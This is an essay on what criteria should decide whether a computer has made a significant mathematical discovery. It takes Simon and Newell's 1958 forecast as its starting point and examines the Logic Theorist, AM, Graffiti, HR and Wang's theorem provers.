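# Criteria for Crediting a Machine with a Significant Mathematical Discovery

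## The forecast, the vocabulary and the three cases

People have argued since the 1950s about when a computer deserves credit for a piece of mathematics and when the credit belongs to the people who built and ran it. Much of that argument goes back to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of artificial intelligence. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions about the next ten years. The second was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The others were that a computer would become world chess champion, that one would write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

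Anyone who wants to score that sentence has to decide what its words mean, because Simon and Newell did not.

### The text and its dates

The paper began as a banquet speech that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 to the Operations Research Society of America, a society for people who apply mathematics to planning and management. The society's journal printed it in its January-February 1958 issue. Simon and Newell presented the content as joint work.

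The ten years end in November 1967 if counted from the speech, and early in 1968 if counted from the printed paper. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of the field, looked forward to a reckoning in November 1967 in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965). Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, counted from 1958. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon himself dated the predictions to the 1957 meeting. November 1967 is probably the better reading, since "the next ten years" meant ten years from the evening Simon spoke. The choice would matter only if a theorem turned up in the few weeks between the two dates.

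The wording needs more care because the word "new" is often left out. It appears in the long extracts from the paper in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), and both Dreyfus and Sullivan kept it. But *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton's survey of computers' contributions to the subject, quotes the forecast as being about "an important mathematical theorem". The mathematician Richard Bellman had already omitted "new" in a March 1958 letter to the journal, an extract of which appears in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). Newell and Simon also omitted it when they restated their prediction in a September 1958 paper with their colleague Cliff Shaw, which Dreyfus quotes.

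Perhaps they left out "new" because they thought it redundant, since nobody can discover what is already known. But without it, a scorer has much more reason to credit a program that independently found a theorem already in the textbooks.

### Theorems, proofs and two ways for a machine to reach them

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without argument as a starting point. A proof is a chain of logical steps from axioms, or from results already proved, to a conclusion, which is then called a theorem. A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted.

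Colton illustrates the difference with perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. For example, 6 is 1 + 2 + 3, and 28 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. It is a theorem that an even number is perfect exactly when it has the form 2ⁿ(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) and the factor in brackets is prime. Setting n to 1 gives 6, and setting it to 2 gives 28. When Colton wrote, it was still a conjecture that no odd number is perfect.

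Checking many examples does not prove a conjecture. Colton once suspected that the number of divisors of a perfect number never divides that number, and he used an algebra program to confirm this for every perfect number up to 10⁵⁴. That gave him the confidence to look for a proof, which he found. The proof was still needed because there are perfect numbers beyond 10⁵⁴, which the program had not checked.

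A theorem prover is a program that searches for a chain of logical steps from given axioms to a given statement. At each point it applies a rule, such as the one that derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". No single step is hard, but there are too many possible chains to try them all. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are a hundred million chains of eight steps, and nearly all of them are useless. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to pick steps that look promising, which shortens the search but may miss a proof that exists.

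Simon's speech was largely about heuristic search, and he insisted on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. He said that a simple algorithm could check a proof, whereas his and Newell's program did the creative part of a scientist's work.

A computer can also settle a statement without this kind of search, by an exhaustive check, which is a computation that goes through every case on a finite list. For example, in "if P, then P or Q", P and Q are each either true or false, so there are four cases, and the statement holds in all of them. A theorem prover could instead derive the same statement from axioms. An exhaustive check amounts to a proof only if somebody has shown that the list is complete. Completeness is obvious in this example, but showing it can be the hardest part in serious mathematics.

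### What each word leaves open

Simon and Newell were more careful with two of their other predictions. They added the exception "unless the rules bar it from competition" to the chess forecast and named critics as the judges for the music forecast, but they gave the theorem forecast no exceptions and no judge.

Simon and Newell forecast a discovery by "a digital computer" but did not indicate how much of the work a person could do before the result stopped being the computer's. People write the program, choose the axioms, usually pick the target, and may adjust the settings between runs. Mathematicians also use computers as calculators inside arguments that are otherwise their own.

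"Discover" is ambiguous in a different way. Simon described the program that he and Newell had built with Shaw as discovering proofs, but the forecast has a machine discovering a theorem. Some readers will therefore require the machine to come up with the statement itself, while others will accept a proof it finds for a statement supplied by a person. Paraphrases can easily lose half of "discover and prove". Bellman's letter mentions discovering theorems but not proving them, while the computer scientist Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay on Daily Papert, mentions computers proving theorems but not discovering them.

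As for "prove", a proof can be accepted and still be wrong. Colton recalls that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years, longer than the whole term of the forecast, before Percy Heawood found the flaw. It is unclear whether a machine proof that was accepted in 1967 but refuted in 1970 would have counted, or whether an argument is a proof if it rests on a computation too long for any person to follow.

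The words "new" and "important" are both needed, because either condition is easy to meet alone. An equation giving the product of two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before is, strictly speaking, a new theorem. Machines had also already proved theorems by 1957. Avigad's *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* mentions a program that the logician Martin Davis had running in 1954, which proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. The word "important" excludes such results, but Simon and Newell did not say whose opinion would decide importance, or how long those people could take to form it. It is also unclear whether a new proof of an old theorem would count as "new".

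Even "within ten years" is inexact, because it leaves open which event must happen in that time. The machine might finish its run in 1966, mathematicians might accept the proof in 1969, and its importance might become clear in 1990.

Still, Simon and Newell took a bigger risk than they had to. An article on American mathematics in Fortune (1958) said a computer might "someday" discover and prove "a brand-new mathematical theorem". That prediction could hardly fail, because it set no deadline and didn't require the theorem to be important.

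### Three test cases

Simon's confidence came from the Logic Theorist, a program he introduced with Newell and Shaw in 1956. It used heuristic search to prove theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to Dreyfus, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems, while a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

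The four colour theorem is the statement that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976. They reduced the problem to a finite list of map fragments, which Colton puts at about 1,500 configurations, and checked the list with programs written for the purpose rather than a general theorem prover. Controversy followed, as henry (1989) recalled in an internet newsgroup post, *Computers in mathematical proofs*.

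The Robbins conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three particular equations. In 1996 EQP, a theorem prover that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they do. Sullivan quotes the press release in which the laboratory stressed that some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on the problem.

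### Why a forecast needs resolution criteria

Two people can agree on every fact in those three paragraphs and still disagree about whether, and when, the forecast came true. To prevent this, forecasters normally set resolution criteria when they make a forecast, stating the conditions under which it will be judged to have come true. Simon and Newell might have written, for example, that by 14 November 1967 a program would print a complete proof of a statement absent from the published literature, with no human help after the start of the run, and that most of a named panel of mathematicians would call the result important. Readers could dispute every part of that forecast and still be able to judge whether it came true.

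Opinions on the forecasts have varied a good deal. Bellman objected at once. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), he thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Simon told Rapaport in 1998 that he regarded the four as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position. In 2019, Acquisition Talk judged that only one of the four, the chess forecast, had come true, some thirty years late. Neither Simon nor Acquisition Talk gave a scoring rule, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree about computers and how much about what the predictions meant.

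Criteria improvised after the fact are little better than none, as an early dispute over a machine's proof shows. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote in a book review that a program by Herbert Gelernter had found a new proof of the *pons asinorum*, Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Ashby said great mathematicians had overlooked this proof for two thousand years. Dreyfus cited this as an example of inflated claims about progress on Simon's forecast. He replied that the theorem was elementary and that the proof went back to Pappus, around 300 AD.

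Papert then retold the story without the computer. According to Papert, Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for a geometry program in 1956, and people tried them out by hand before any program existed. The rules led to an elegant proof that compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with its mirror image ACB. Side AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A is the same in both, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" a proof became "a computer invented" one. Papert conceded that the proof was "not entirely new" and thought that whether the theorem was important was a matter of taste.

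Ashby, Dreyfus and Papert applied different tests. Ashby believed the proof settled whether a machine could produce something new, but he did not claim that the theorem was important. Dreyfus objected both that the proof was old and that the theorem was trivial. Papert's history bears on whether a machine did the work at all. Since nobody had fixed the tests beforehand, each could pick the one that suited his case.

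Criteria written after the event can be biased in either direction, because the person who writes them already knows the candidates and can see which results a given rule will let in. Papert complained of critics who always ask for one more condition, dismissing a chess program because people programmed it and a program that learns because it learned under artificial conditions. An enthusiast can loosen the criteria by leaving out "new" or by treating "discover" as another word for "prove".

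It is too late to hold Simon and Newell to any criteria, but a scorer can still define what each word of the forecast requires before looking at a particular case. The scorer can also separate a strict reading, which demands every criterion in full, from a lenient one, which accepts the weakest sense the words allow. If the two readings give different answers, the scorer can identify which word caused the difference.

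## Discovering a theorem and finding its proof

Mathematicians use "discover" for several achievements that need not go together. Someone may come up with a statement worth proving, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone may also prove a statement that another person posed. People also discover concepts and methods, which can remain useful beyond the problem they were meant for. Évariste Galois introduced algebraic structures called groups while showing that some polynomial equations have no general solution, and Colton thinks the groups mattered more in the long run than the result.

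Colton sorts mathematical discoveries into three kinds. A mathematician can find an important new concept, conjecture, theorem, proof or algorithm; revise an earlier result, by spotting a flaw or simplifying a proof; or derive a new method, such as a proof strategy or a general way of constructing concepts. Colton took the 1958 forecast to be about new results rather than new methods. When he surveyed the field in 2002, he found that computers had contributed new concepts, conjectures, theorems and proofs, but no new method that mathematicians could use.

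This generous classification counts a proof as a discovery even if the statement is a century old, and an important conjecture even if nobody can prove it. Computers had already made plenty of discoveries by that standard, but Colton's reading of "discover and prove" led him to conclude that the forecast had not come true.

### Two demands on one machine

Colton treated the two verbs as two demands, which one machine has to meet for the same theorem. Step by step, his argument is:

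1. The forecast came true only if a computer both discovered a theorem and proved it.
2. The theorem must also be one that mathematicians would describe as important.
3. Theorem provers had proved important theorems, notably the Robbins conjecture, but people had posed them.
4. Other programs had proposed statements that interested mathematicians, but had not proved them.
5. A few programs had done both, but only for results that mathematicians did not regard as important.
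6. So by 2002 no computer had done what Simon and Newell forecast.

The programs that both discovered a theorem and proved it came closest to the forecast. Colton mentions work on groups, which textbooks usually define with several axioms. Researchers at Argonne generated candidate equations exhaustively and used the theorem prover Otter to show that some of them could each replace the whole set. Colton also includes new geometry theorems that Shang-Ching Chou found with a prover. That seems to give the computer too much credit, since Chou guessed the statements himself in one of his three approaches.

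Colton's own program, HR, is a clearer case. HR starts with a few concepts and examples and builds new concepts from them. If two concepts have exactly the same examples, HR conjectures that they are equivalent. In finite algebra, it then passes the conjecture to Otter. If Otter finds no proof, a program called MACE looks for a counterexample. HR adds any counterexample MACE finds to its examples so that it makes fewer false conjectures later.

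One of HR's results concerns quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which every element appears exactly once in each row and each column. HR conjectured and proved that if a quasigroup obeys the rule (a∗b)∗(b∗a) = a, then a∗b and b∗a are different whenever a and b are different. The proof is short. Suppose a∗b and b∗a were the same element c. The rule would give c∗c = a, and with a and b swapped it would give c∗c = b, so a and b would be the same.

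So a program had discovered and proved a theorem by 2002, but the theorem lacked importance. Colton wanted results like this one as extra constraints to speed up computer searches, and he did not present it as a major advance. He allowed that mathematicians might come to value some of these results later.

### Programs that proposed statements

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti makes conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points, or nodes, with lines between some of them. Graph theorists describe graphs by numbers such as the chromatic number, which is the fewest colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours. Graffiti looks for inequalities between sums of such numbers. It discards candidates that look trivial or weak and tests the rest on a database of graphs. If an inequality survives and Fajtlowicz cannot easily prove it, he sends it to graph theorists. Colton counted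 more than 60 published papers that investigate Graffiti's conjectures.

Some of the conjectures are false. Conjecture 18, in the form Colton gives, is that a graph's chromatic number plus its radius is never more than the largest number of lines at any node plus the number of nodes with that many lines. The radius is the number of steps within which the best-placed node can reach every other node. A graph theorist found a counterexample, and one is not hard to construct. A chain of seven nodes with an eighth attached to the middle one has chromatic number 2 and radius 3, which add up to 5. The middle node has 3 lines and no other node has as many, so the second sum is 3 plus 1, or 4.

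Passing Graffiti's test is therefore weak evidence that a conjecture is true. At most, Graffiti discovered the theorems among its conjectures, and people had to find out which those were. Another program, AutoGraphiX, helped by refuting three of the conjectures.

NumbersWithNames, which Colton and his colleagues developed from HR, does something similar for sequences of whole numbers. A user picks a sequence, and the program compares it with about a thousand well-known ones to find patterns, such as one sequence containing another. It ranks the resulting conjectures by how unlikely the match would be for a randomly chosen sequence. One conjecture was that a perfect number written in binary always contains a prime number of 1s. For example, 6 is 110, 28 is 11100 and 496 is 111110000.

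Colton called this conjecture unobvious, and he proved it. For even perfect numbers, the proof is easy once someone has thought of the statement. These numbers have the form 2ⁿ(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which in binary is n + 1 ones followed by n zeros. The factor in brackets must be prime, which is possible only if n + 1 is prime. The program noticed the pattern, which was most of the achievement. In the Robbins case, by contrast, people supplied the statement and the proof was the hard part.

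### What AM found

People have made bolder claims about AM, the program that was the subject of Douglas Lenat's Stanford doctorate in the 1970s. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls Lenat telling him that AM had discovered nontrivial theorems. Wolfram replied, "What theorems?", and asked what Lenat had put in and what he had got out. Lenat's thesis drafts contain much of the answer.

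Lenat built a lot into AM. According to Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, it had 242 heuristics and began with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets and bags (like sets, but able to contain the same thing more than once). AM kept a list of up to 4,000 tasks and repeatedly carried out the one with the highest score. A task might be to find examples of a concept or to create a new concept by running an operation backwards.

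A chapter draft called *Results* (1976) lists the tasks from one good run of AM. AM reversed multiplication to get an operation that gives every way of writing a number as a product of numbers greater than 1. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM then kept only the products made entirely of primes and found exactly one for each number it tried. The user renamed the resulting conjecture "The unique factorization theorem".

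In the abstract of *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat listed unique factorization among the theorems AM had rediscovered. AM had not proved it, and it was a theorem only because people had proved it long before. In *Evaluating AM* (1976), Lenat wrote that AM examined conjectures formally only "in trivial ways".

The name matters even more in the case of Goldbach's conjecture. *Results* reports that AM found that every even number it tried was a sum of primes, and that the user renamed this "Goldbach's conjecture". Taken literally, AM's observation is trivial, because every even number is a sum of twos. Goldbach's conjecture is hard because it allows only two primes. A footnote soon afterwards mentions two primes, so Lenat's summary may just be loosely worded. But the summary alone does not show whether AM had reached Goldbach's conjecture or only the trivial statement.

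Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, raised a similar doubt about AM's discovery of numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal and had generalised it into a test for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called Canonize, which AM used only for this step, then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same size became identical. Lenat named the resulting bags of T's "Numbers". Haase argued that, by naming them, Lenat had supplied the connection between these bags and the idea of number.

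It is also unclear how much the user steered AM. In *Evaluating AM*, Lenat wrote that all the discoveries he reported came from "totally unguided runs". But in the run he listed task by task, the user supplied better algorithms for square roots, factorizations and divisors. Users could also influence the program by naming a concept. Colton and colleagues explain that AM took a name as a sign that the user found the concept interesting, and that 33 of the 43 heuristics for judging concepts relied on interest derived from elsewhere.

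In 1984 the computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM. According to Colton and colleagues, they particularly criticized AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's description of his work, and Lenat replied. The criticism about accuracy is more serious here, because most of what outsiders know about AM's discoveries comes from Lenat's descriptions. Ritchie's *Learning from am* (1991) added that very little later work had built on the apparent breakthrough.

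Lenat was most careful about credit in *Maximally-Divisible Numbers* (1976), an appendix on what he considered one of AM's two best ideas. A maximally divisible number has more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six. AM defined the set, found some members, factored them and found a rough pattern in the exponents, which are 3, 2 and 1 for 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. AM could go no further because it had no concept of logarithms or real numbers. Lenat, with help from Randall Davis, used calculus to work out a formula for the exponents, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth supplied a proof of one of the main steps. Lenat then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same set in 1915.

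Lenat also conjectured that rounding the exponents from his formula gives exactly the maximally divisible numbers. He checked this by computer for up to 1,500 divisors and found one exception, the number 4. He named the conjecture "AM's conjecture" and considered it the only interesting new mathematics that AM had directly motivated. The name gives AM too much credit, because AM supplied the concept but could not have stated the conjecture. AM seems to deserve credit for proposing some good concepts and noticing some patterns in them, but not for proving a theorem.

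### The objection from Wiles

People do not hold each other to Colton's two demands. Andrew Wiles is famous for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Fermat had stated it more than 350 years earlier. Nobody thinks less of Wiles's achievement because Fermat posed the problem, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine pose its own. Colton's classification supports this objection, since it counts an important proof as a discovery.

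Simon and Newell used both "discover" and "prove". If proving somebody else's conjecture were enough, they could have written only "prove". They also wrote that the computer would discover a theorem, not a proof. Wiles discovered a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be odd to say that he discovered the theorem.

This reply is good but not decisive. Colton and colleagues call a statement a theorem only once it has an unrefuted proof, and they treat Fermat's Last Theorem as an exception to normal usage. On that definition, a person or machine that first proves a conjecture discovers that it is a theorem. Simon and Newell may also not have chosen every word carefully. They dropped "new" from the forecast within the year, and Simon described the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs.

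It is also reasonable to demand both the theorem and its proof, because mathematicians often work them out together. Colton took the divisors of a number as the nodes of a graph and drew a line between two of them whenever one divided the other. He wanted to know which numbers give a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines. He had a computer test the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that 30 failed, and reasoned that every number with three or more different prime factors must fail too. He continued in this way and reached the complete answer without first having a finished conjecture to prove. The graph can be drawn without crossing lines exactly when the number is 1 or has the form p, p², p³, pq or p²q, where p and q are different primes.

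Famous theorems tend to be conjectured by one person and proved by another. A conjecture often becomes famous because good mathematicians have failed to prove it, and the person who posed it may be long dead by the time somebody succeeds. A theorem that a machine stated and proved in a single run would have no such history, so it would need some other claim to importance. Requiring the machine to both state and prove the theorem therefore also makes the requirement of importance harder to meet.

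A strict reading of the forecast should still require the machine to both discover the theorem and prove it, since the text requires both. On a lenient reading, the first proof of somebody else's conjecture can count. Graffiti, NumbersWithNames and AM fail on either reading, because no ordinary sense of "prove" covers a conjecture without a proof.

### Results that nobody has read

A machine might also find something that nobody looks at until later. This happened, briefly, in 1961, when Alexander Hurwitz was using an IBM 7090 at UCLA to look for Mersenne primes, primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1. He used the Lucas-Lehmer test. For an odd prime p, the test starts with 4 and repeatedly squares the result and subtracts 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1. That number is prime exactly when the remainder is 0 after p − 2 rounds. For p = 5, the number is 31 and the remainders are 14,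 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. For p = 4423, the test took about 50 minutes.

Hurwitz's computer found two primes that beat the existing record, 2⁴²⁵³ − 1 and then 2⁴⁴²³ − 1. According to Colton, Hurwitz read the larger one first because of how the output was laid out. People have since disagreed about whether the smaller one was ever the largest known prime. The computer had found it before the larger one, but no person knew about it until the larger one was already known.

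The story is uncertain. PrimePages' *Mersenne Mosts*, whose author wrote the account from memory, reports that Hurwitz saw the smaller prime first and celebrated for a while before he read the rest. In that version, the smaller prime held the record for less than 15 minutes.

A discovery is usually dated from when a person notices it. In the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer computing project, Curtis Cooper's computer reported a record prime on 17 September 2015, but nobody noticed until 7 January 2016, which became the official discovery date. Caldwell, in *49th Known Mersenne Prime Discovered*, cites the Hurwitz case as a precedent, though the delay there was much shorter. Smithsonian magazine's *Missouri Mathematicians Discover New Prime Number* quotes Cooper as saying "we went four months here without discovering it".

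GIMPS had to choose between dates again in 2024, when it found a prime using a probable-prime test for the first time. Such a test gives strong evidence that a number is prime but does not prove it. GIMPS dated the discovery from the Lucas-Lehmer test that proved the number prime, so it did not count having the right candidate as a discovery until the proof was done.

The convention about noticing makes sense for the title of "largest known prime", because somebody has to know the prime, but less sense for a forecast about what a computer will discover. If a program had printed an important new theorem and its proof on 13 November 1967, and its operators had read the printout a week later, it would be pedantic to say the computer had missed the deadline.

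A human reader matters more when the output doesn't have a clear meaning of its own. Anyone who knew the Lucas-Lehmer test could have read the same two primes off Hurwitz's printout, in either order, but Lenat had to decide that AM's bags of T's were numbers. A reasonable rule would date a discovery from the end of the run if the output gives the result in terms whose meaning was clear before the run began.

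## Novelty, rediscovery and the Logic Theorist

Whatever date a scorer gives a discovery, someone else may have made it earlier. AM reached the maximally divisible numbers independently of Ramanujan, who had defined them about sixty years before. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody has had it before. Boden also expected a creative idea to be valuable, but that is a separate question from whether it is new.

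To decide whether a result was new to a machine, one has to know what the machine started with. Historical novelty depends on what everyone else has done, so people search the published literature and ask specialists. A single earlier paper is enough to refute a claim of historical novelty, but no search can fully confirm one because nobody can check everything that has been done.

A new theorem is a statement that nobody had proved before. A new proof of a known theorem establishes the same result by a different argument. Mathematicians publish such proofs, especially short ones, and Colton cites a much simpler 1996 proof of the four colour theorem. In an independent rediscovery, the finder reaches a known result without having seen it, as AM did. A retrieved result is one that the finder looked up.

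The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems in his papers, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems that nobody had marked as solved, and partial progress on ten others. Such retrieval is very useful because it saves mathematicians from working on questions that somebody has already answered, but GPT-5 did not prove the ten results.

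A theorem is harder to classify as new or rediscovered when its earlier proofs have been lost. John Conway studied the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, in which each term describes the one before it. For example, 21 consists of one 2 and one 1, which gives 1211. Conway proved that each term is eventually about 1.3036 times as long as the one before. He and Mike Guy each proved a more general theorem that covers almost every other starting number, but according to Colton both proofs were lost. Doron Zeilberger then wrote a program that proved it again. The theorem was not historically new, but Zeilberger's was the only proof anyone could read. The published record is the better standard for scoring a forecast, because other people can check it.

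### How the Logic Theorist searched

The Logic Theorist started with the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* for propositional logic and any theorems that came before the one it was trying to prove. In modern symbols, ¬p means "not p", p ∨ q means "p or q, or both", and p → q means "if p, then q". *Principia* defines p → q as shorthand for ¬p ∨ q. Three of its five axioms are enough to follow the examples below:

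- Axiom 1.2: (p ∨ p) → p
- Axiom 1.3: q → (p ∨ q)
- Axiom 1.5: (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r))

The program had three main methods. Substitution replaces a letter with any formula throughout an axiom or an earlier theorem. Detachment uses the rule that q follows from p and p → q, so if the program already has p → q, it can prove q by proving p. Chaining uses the rule that p → r follows from p → q and q → r, so if the program has one of those two implications, it can try to prove the other.

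Theorem 2.01 needs only substitution and the definition. It is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means that a statement is false if it implies its own falsehood. The proof is:

1. Take axiom 1.2, (p ∨ p) → p.
2. Put ¬p in place of p. This gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p.
3. By the definition, ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p. So the formula becomes (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which is the theorem.

The program worked backwards from the theorem, although the written proof runs forward from the axiom. It compared the theorem with the formulas on its list until it found one that substitution could turn into the theorem. Working forwards would have been hopeless, because one can substitute infinitely many formulas for p in axiom 1.2, and nearly all the results are irrelevant to the theorem.

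If substitution failed, the program used detachment or chaining to replace the goal with a new problem, then tried substitution on that. Theorem 2.55, ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q), illustrates detachment. If X stands for the second half, (p ∨ q) → q, the goal is ¬p → X. Replacing q with X in theorem 2.53, (p ∨ q) → (¬p → q), gives (p ∨ X) → (¬p → X). The right-hand side is the goal, so by detachment it is enough to prove p ∨ X, which is theorem 2.25 and was already on the list.

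In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) ran a 1963 version of the program on a simulated IBM computer, and it found this proof with only four attempts at substitution. Harder theorems produced many more subproblems, most of which led nowhere, so the program needed a limit. The 1956 version stopped taking up new subproblems after about fifty attempts.

### The test on 52 theorems

Newell, Shaw and Simon reported their main test in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). They gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order, and it proved 38. After each attempt, they added the theorem to the program's list, whether or not the program had proved it.

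Most of the 14 failures came from limits on time or memory. The program took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, that p is false if "p or q" is false. It stopped after 23 minutes without proving theorem 2.31, which only moves the brackets in "p or q or r".

The Logic Theorist could not have proved theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, even with more time. A person can prove it easily by taking theorem 2.11, p ∨ ¬p, and using theorem 2.12 to replace ¬p with ¬¬¬p. But this is a kind of chaining through "or", and the Logic Theorist chained only through "if". The 1963 version, which Einar Stefferud wrote for teaching, did prove 2.13, because Stefferud had mistakenly let the program chain through any connective. That isn't valid in general, but it is valid for "or".

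For decades, the figure of 38 proved theorems rested on the original team's account. Moews and Shrager have now tested the 1956 design as well, which had probably never run on a computer. Newell and Simon had tried it by hand, with Simon's wife, children and students playing the parts of the machine. In the new test, the 1956 design proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The 1963 version proved 33, plus two by doubtful steps.

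These numbers make 38 believable, but they don't reproduce it exactly. The 1957 version was a different program, and its time and memory limits are unknown. Moews also had to repair the 1956 code, which could keep substituting into the same formula forever. The code had no instructions for printing a proof, so it could only report that it had found one.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems that Whitehead and Russell had already stated and that Newell, Shaw and Simon gave it in a list. It therefore rediscovered at most the proofs, although people sometimes say it rediscovered the theorems. The order of the list also helped somewhat, because a textbook usually puts a theorem soon after the results its proof needs. But the list contained no proofs, so those the program found were new to it.

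### The shorter proof of theorem 2.85

The result that came closest to a historical novelty was theorem 2.85, which was not part of the test because the test ended at theorem 2.64. The theorem is ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)). Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, points out that it is easy to see why this is true. If p is true, the right-hand side is true. If p is false, both sides reduce to q → r. Whitehead and Russell could not argue this way because they had committed to deriving everything from their axioms. Their derivation took six steps and used three earlier theorems.

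The Logic Theorist found a shorter and more direct derivation. Simon showed it to Russell, who by one historian's account "responded with delight".

Pratt asked in 2011 whether anybody knew what the program's proof was. It may or may not have been the following one, which uses only the program's methods and works backwards from the goal:

1. The goal ends in p ∨ (q → r), which by definition is p ∨ (¬q ∨ r). Substitution in axiom 1.5 gives (¬q ∨ (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (¬q ∨ r)). The left-hand side is the same as q → (p ∨ r). So by chaining it is enough to prove ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r)).
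2. Theorem 2.06 is (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)). Putting q for p, p ∨ q for q and p ∨ r for r gives (q → (p ∨ q)) → (((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r))). The right-hand side is now the formula from step 1, so by detachment it is enough to prove q → (p ∨ q).
3. This is axiom 1.3.

The proof is so short that it may not have been historically new. "New" here seems to mean "not in *Principia*". The book was over forty years old by then, and a logician could easily have noticed such a shortcut without thinking it worth publishing. Pratt makes the safer claim that this was the first time a computer program improved on a published proof.

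The proof does not fulfill the 1958 forecast on either reading. A lenient reader can count a proof as a discovery, but the forecast was about a new theorem, and 2.85 had been a theorem since 1910. The program also seems to have found the proof before Simon gave his speech.

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a short paper on the proof, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it. There are two accounts of why. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, an undated page from Swarthmore College, reports that the team had listed the program as a co-author and that the journal would not publish a paper by a machine. In the other account, the journal did not consider a new proof of an elementary theorem notable.

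The first story has the better source, though not a very good one. Pratt found it attributed to the Babbage Institute and repeated in a book by Sašo Džeroski and Ljupčo Todorovski. He traced the second to an encyclopedia article that cited Daniel Crevier's history of artificial intelligence, but could not find it in Crevier's book. Moews and Shrager list a working paper of January 1958 that names "L. T." as its first author. This confirms the co-authorship but not why the journal refused the paper, which only a letter from the editor could settle. The editor may have had both reasons. The journal did not object in either story that the proof was old.

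### Wang's faster programs

Hao Wang thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made an easy task look hard. In the summer of 1958 he wrote three programs for an IBM 704, which he described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The first program proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds, while the Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes. It also took about 6 seconds to prove theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove. It proved all of the 200-plus theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes, 34 of which it spent reading and printing. The difference in computers cannot explain why the Logic Theorist failed to prove a theorem that Wang's program proved in seconds.

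Wang's method works on lines with an arrow in the middle, such as ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p. A line is correct if at least one formula on the right is true whenever all those on the left are. Fixed rules remove one connective at a time. A formula that begins with "not" moves to the other side and loses the "not", and an "or" on the right becomes a comma. For theorem 2.45 the lines are:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p
2. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q
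3. p ⇒ p ∨ q
4. p ⇒ p, q

In the last line p is on both sides, so the line is correct, and so is the theorem. Other rules split a line into two, and both must be correct. Every step removes a connective, so the process always ends, and it doesn't depend on guessing which step looks promising. If the statement isn't a theorem, some final line has no letter on both sides, and that line gives a counterexample.

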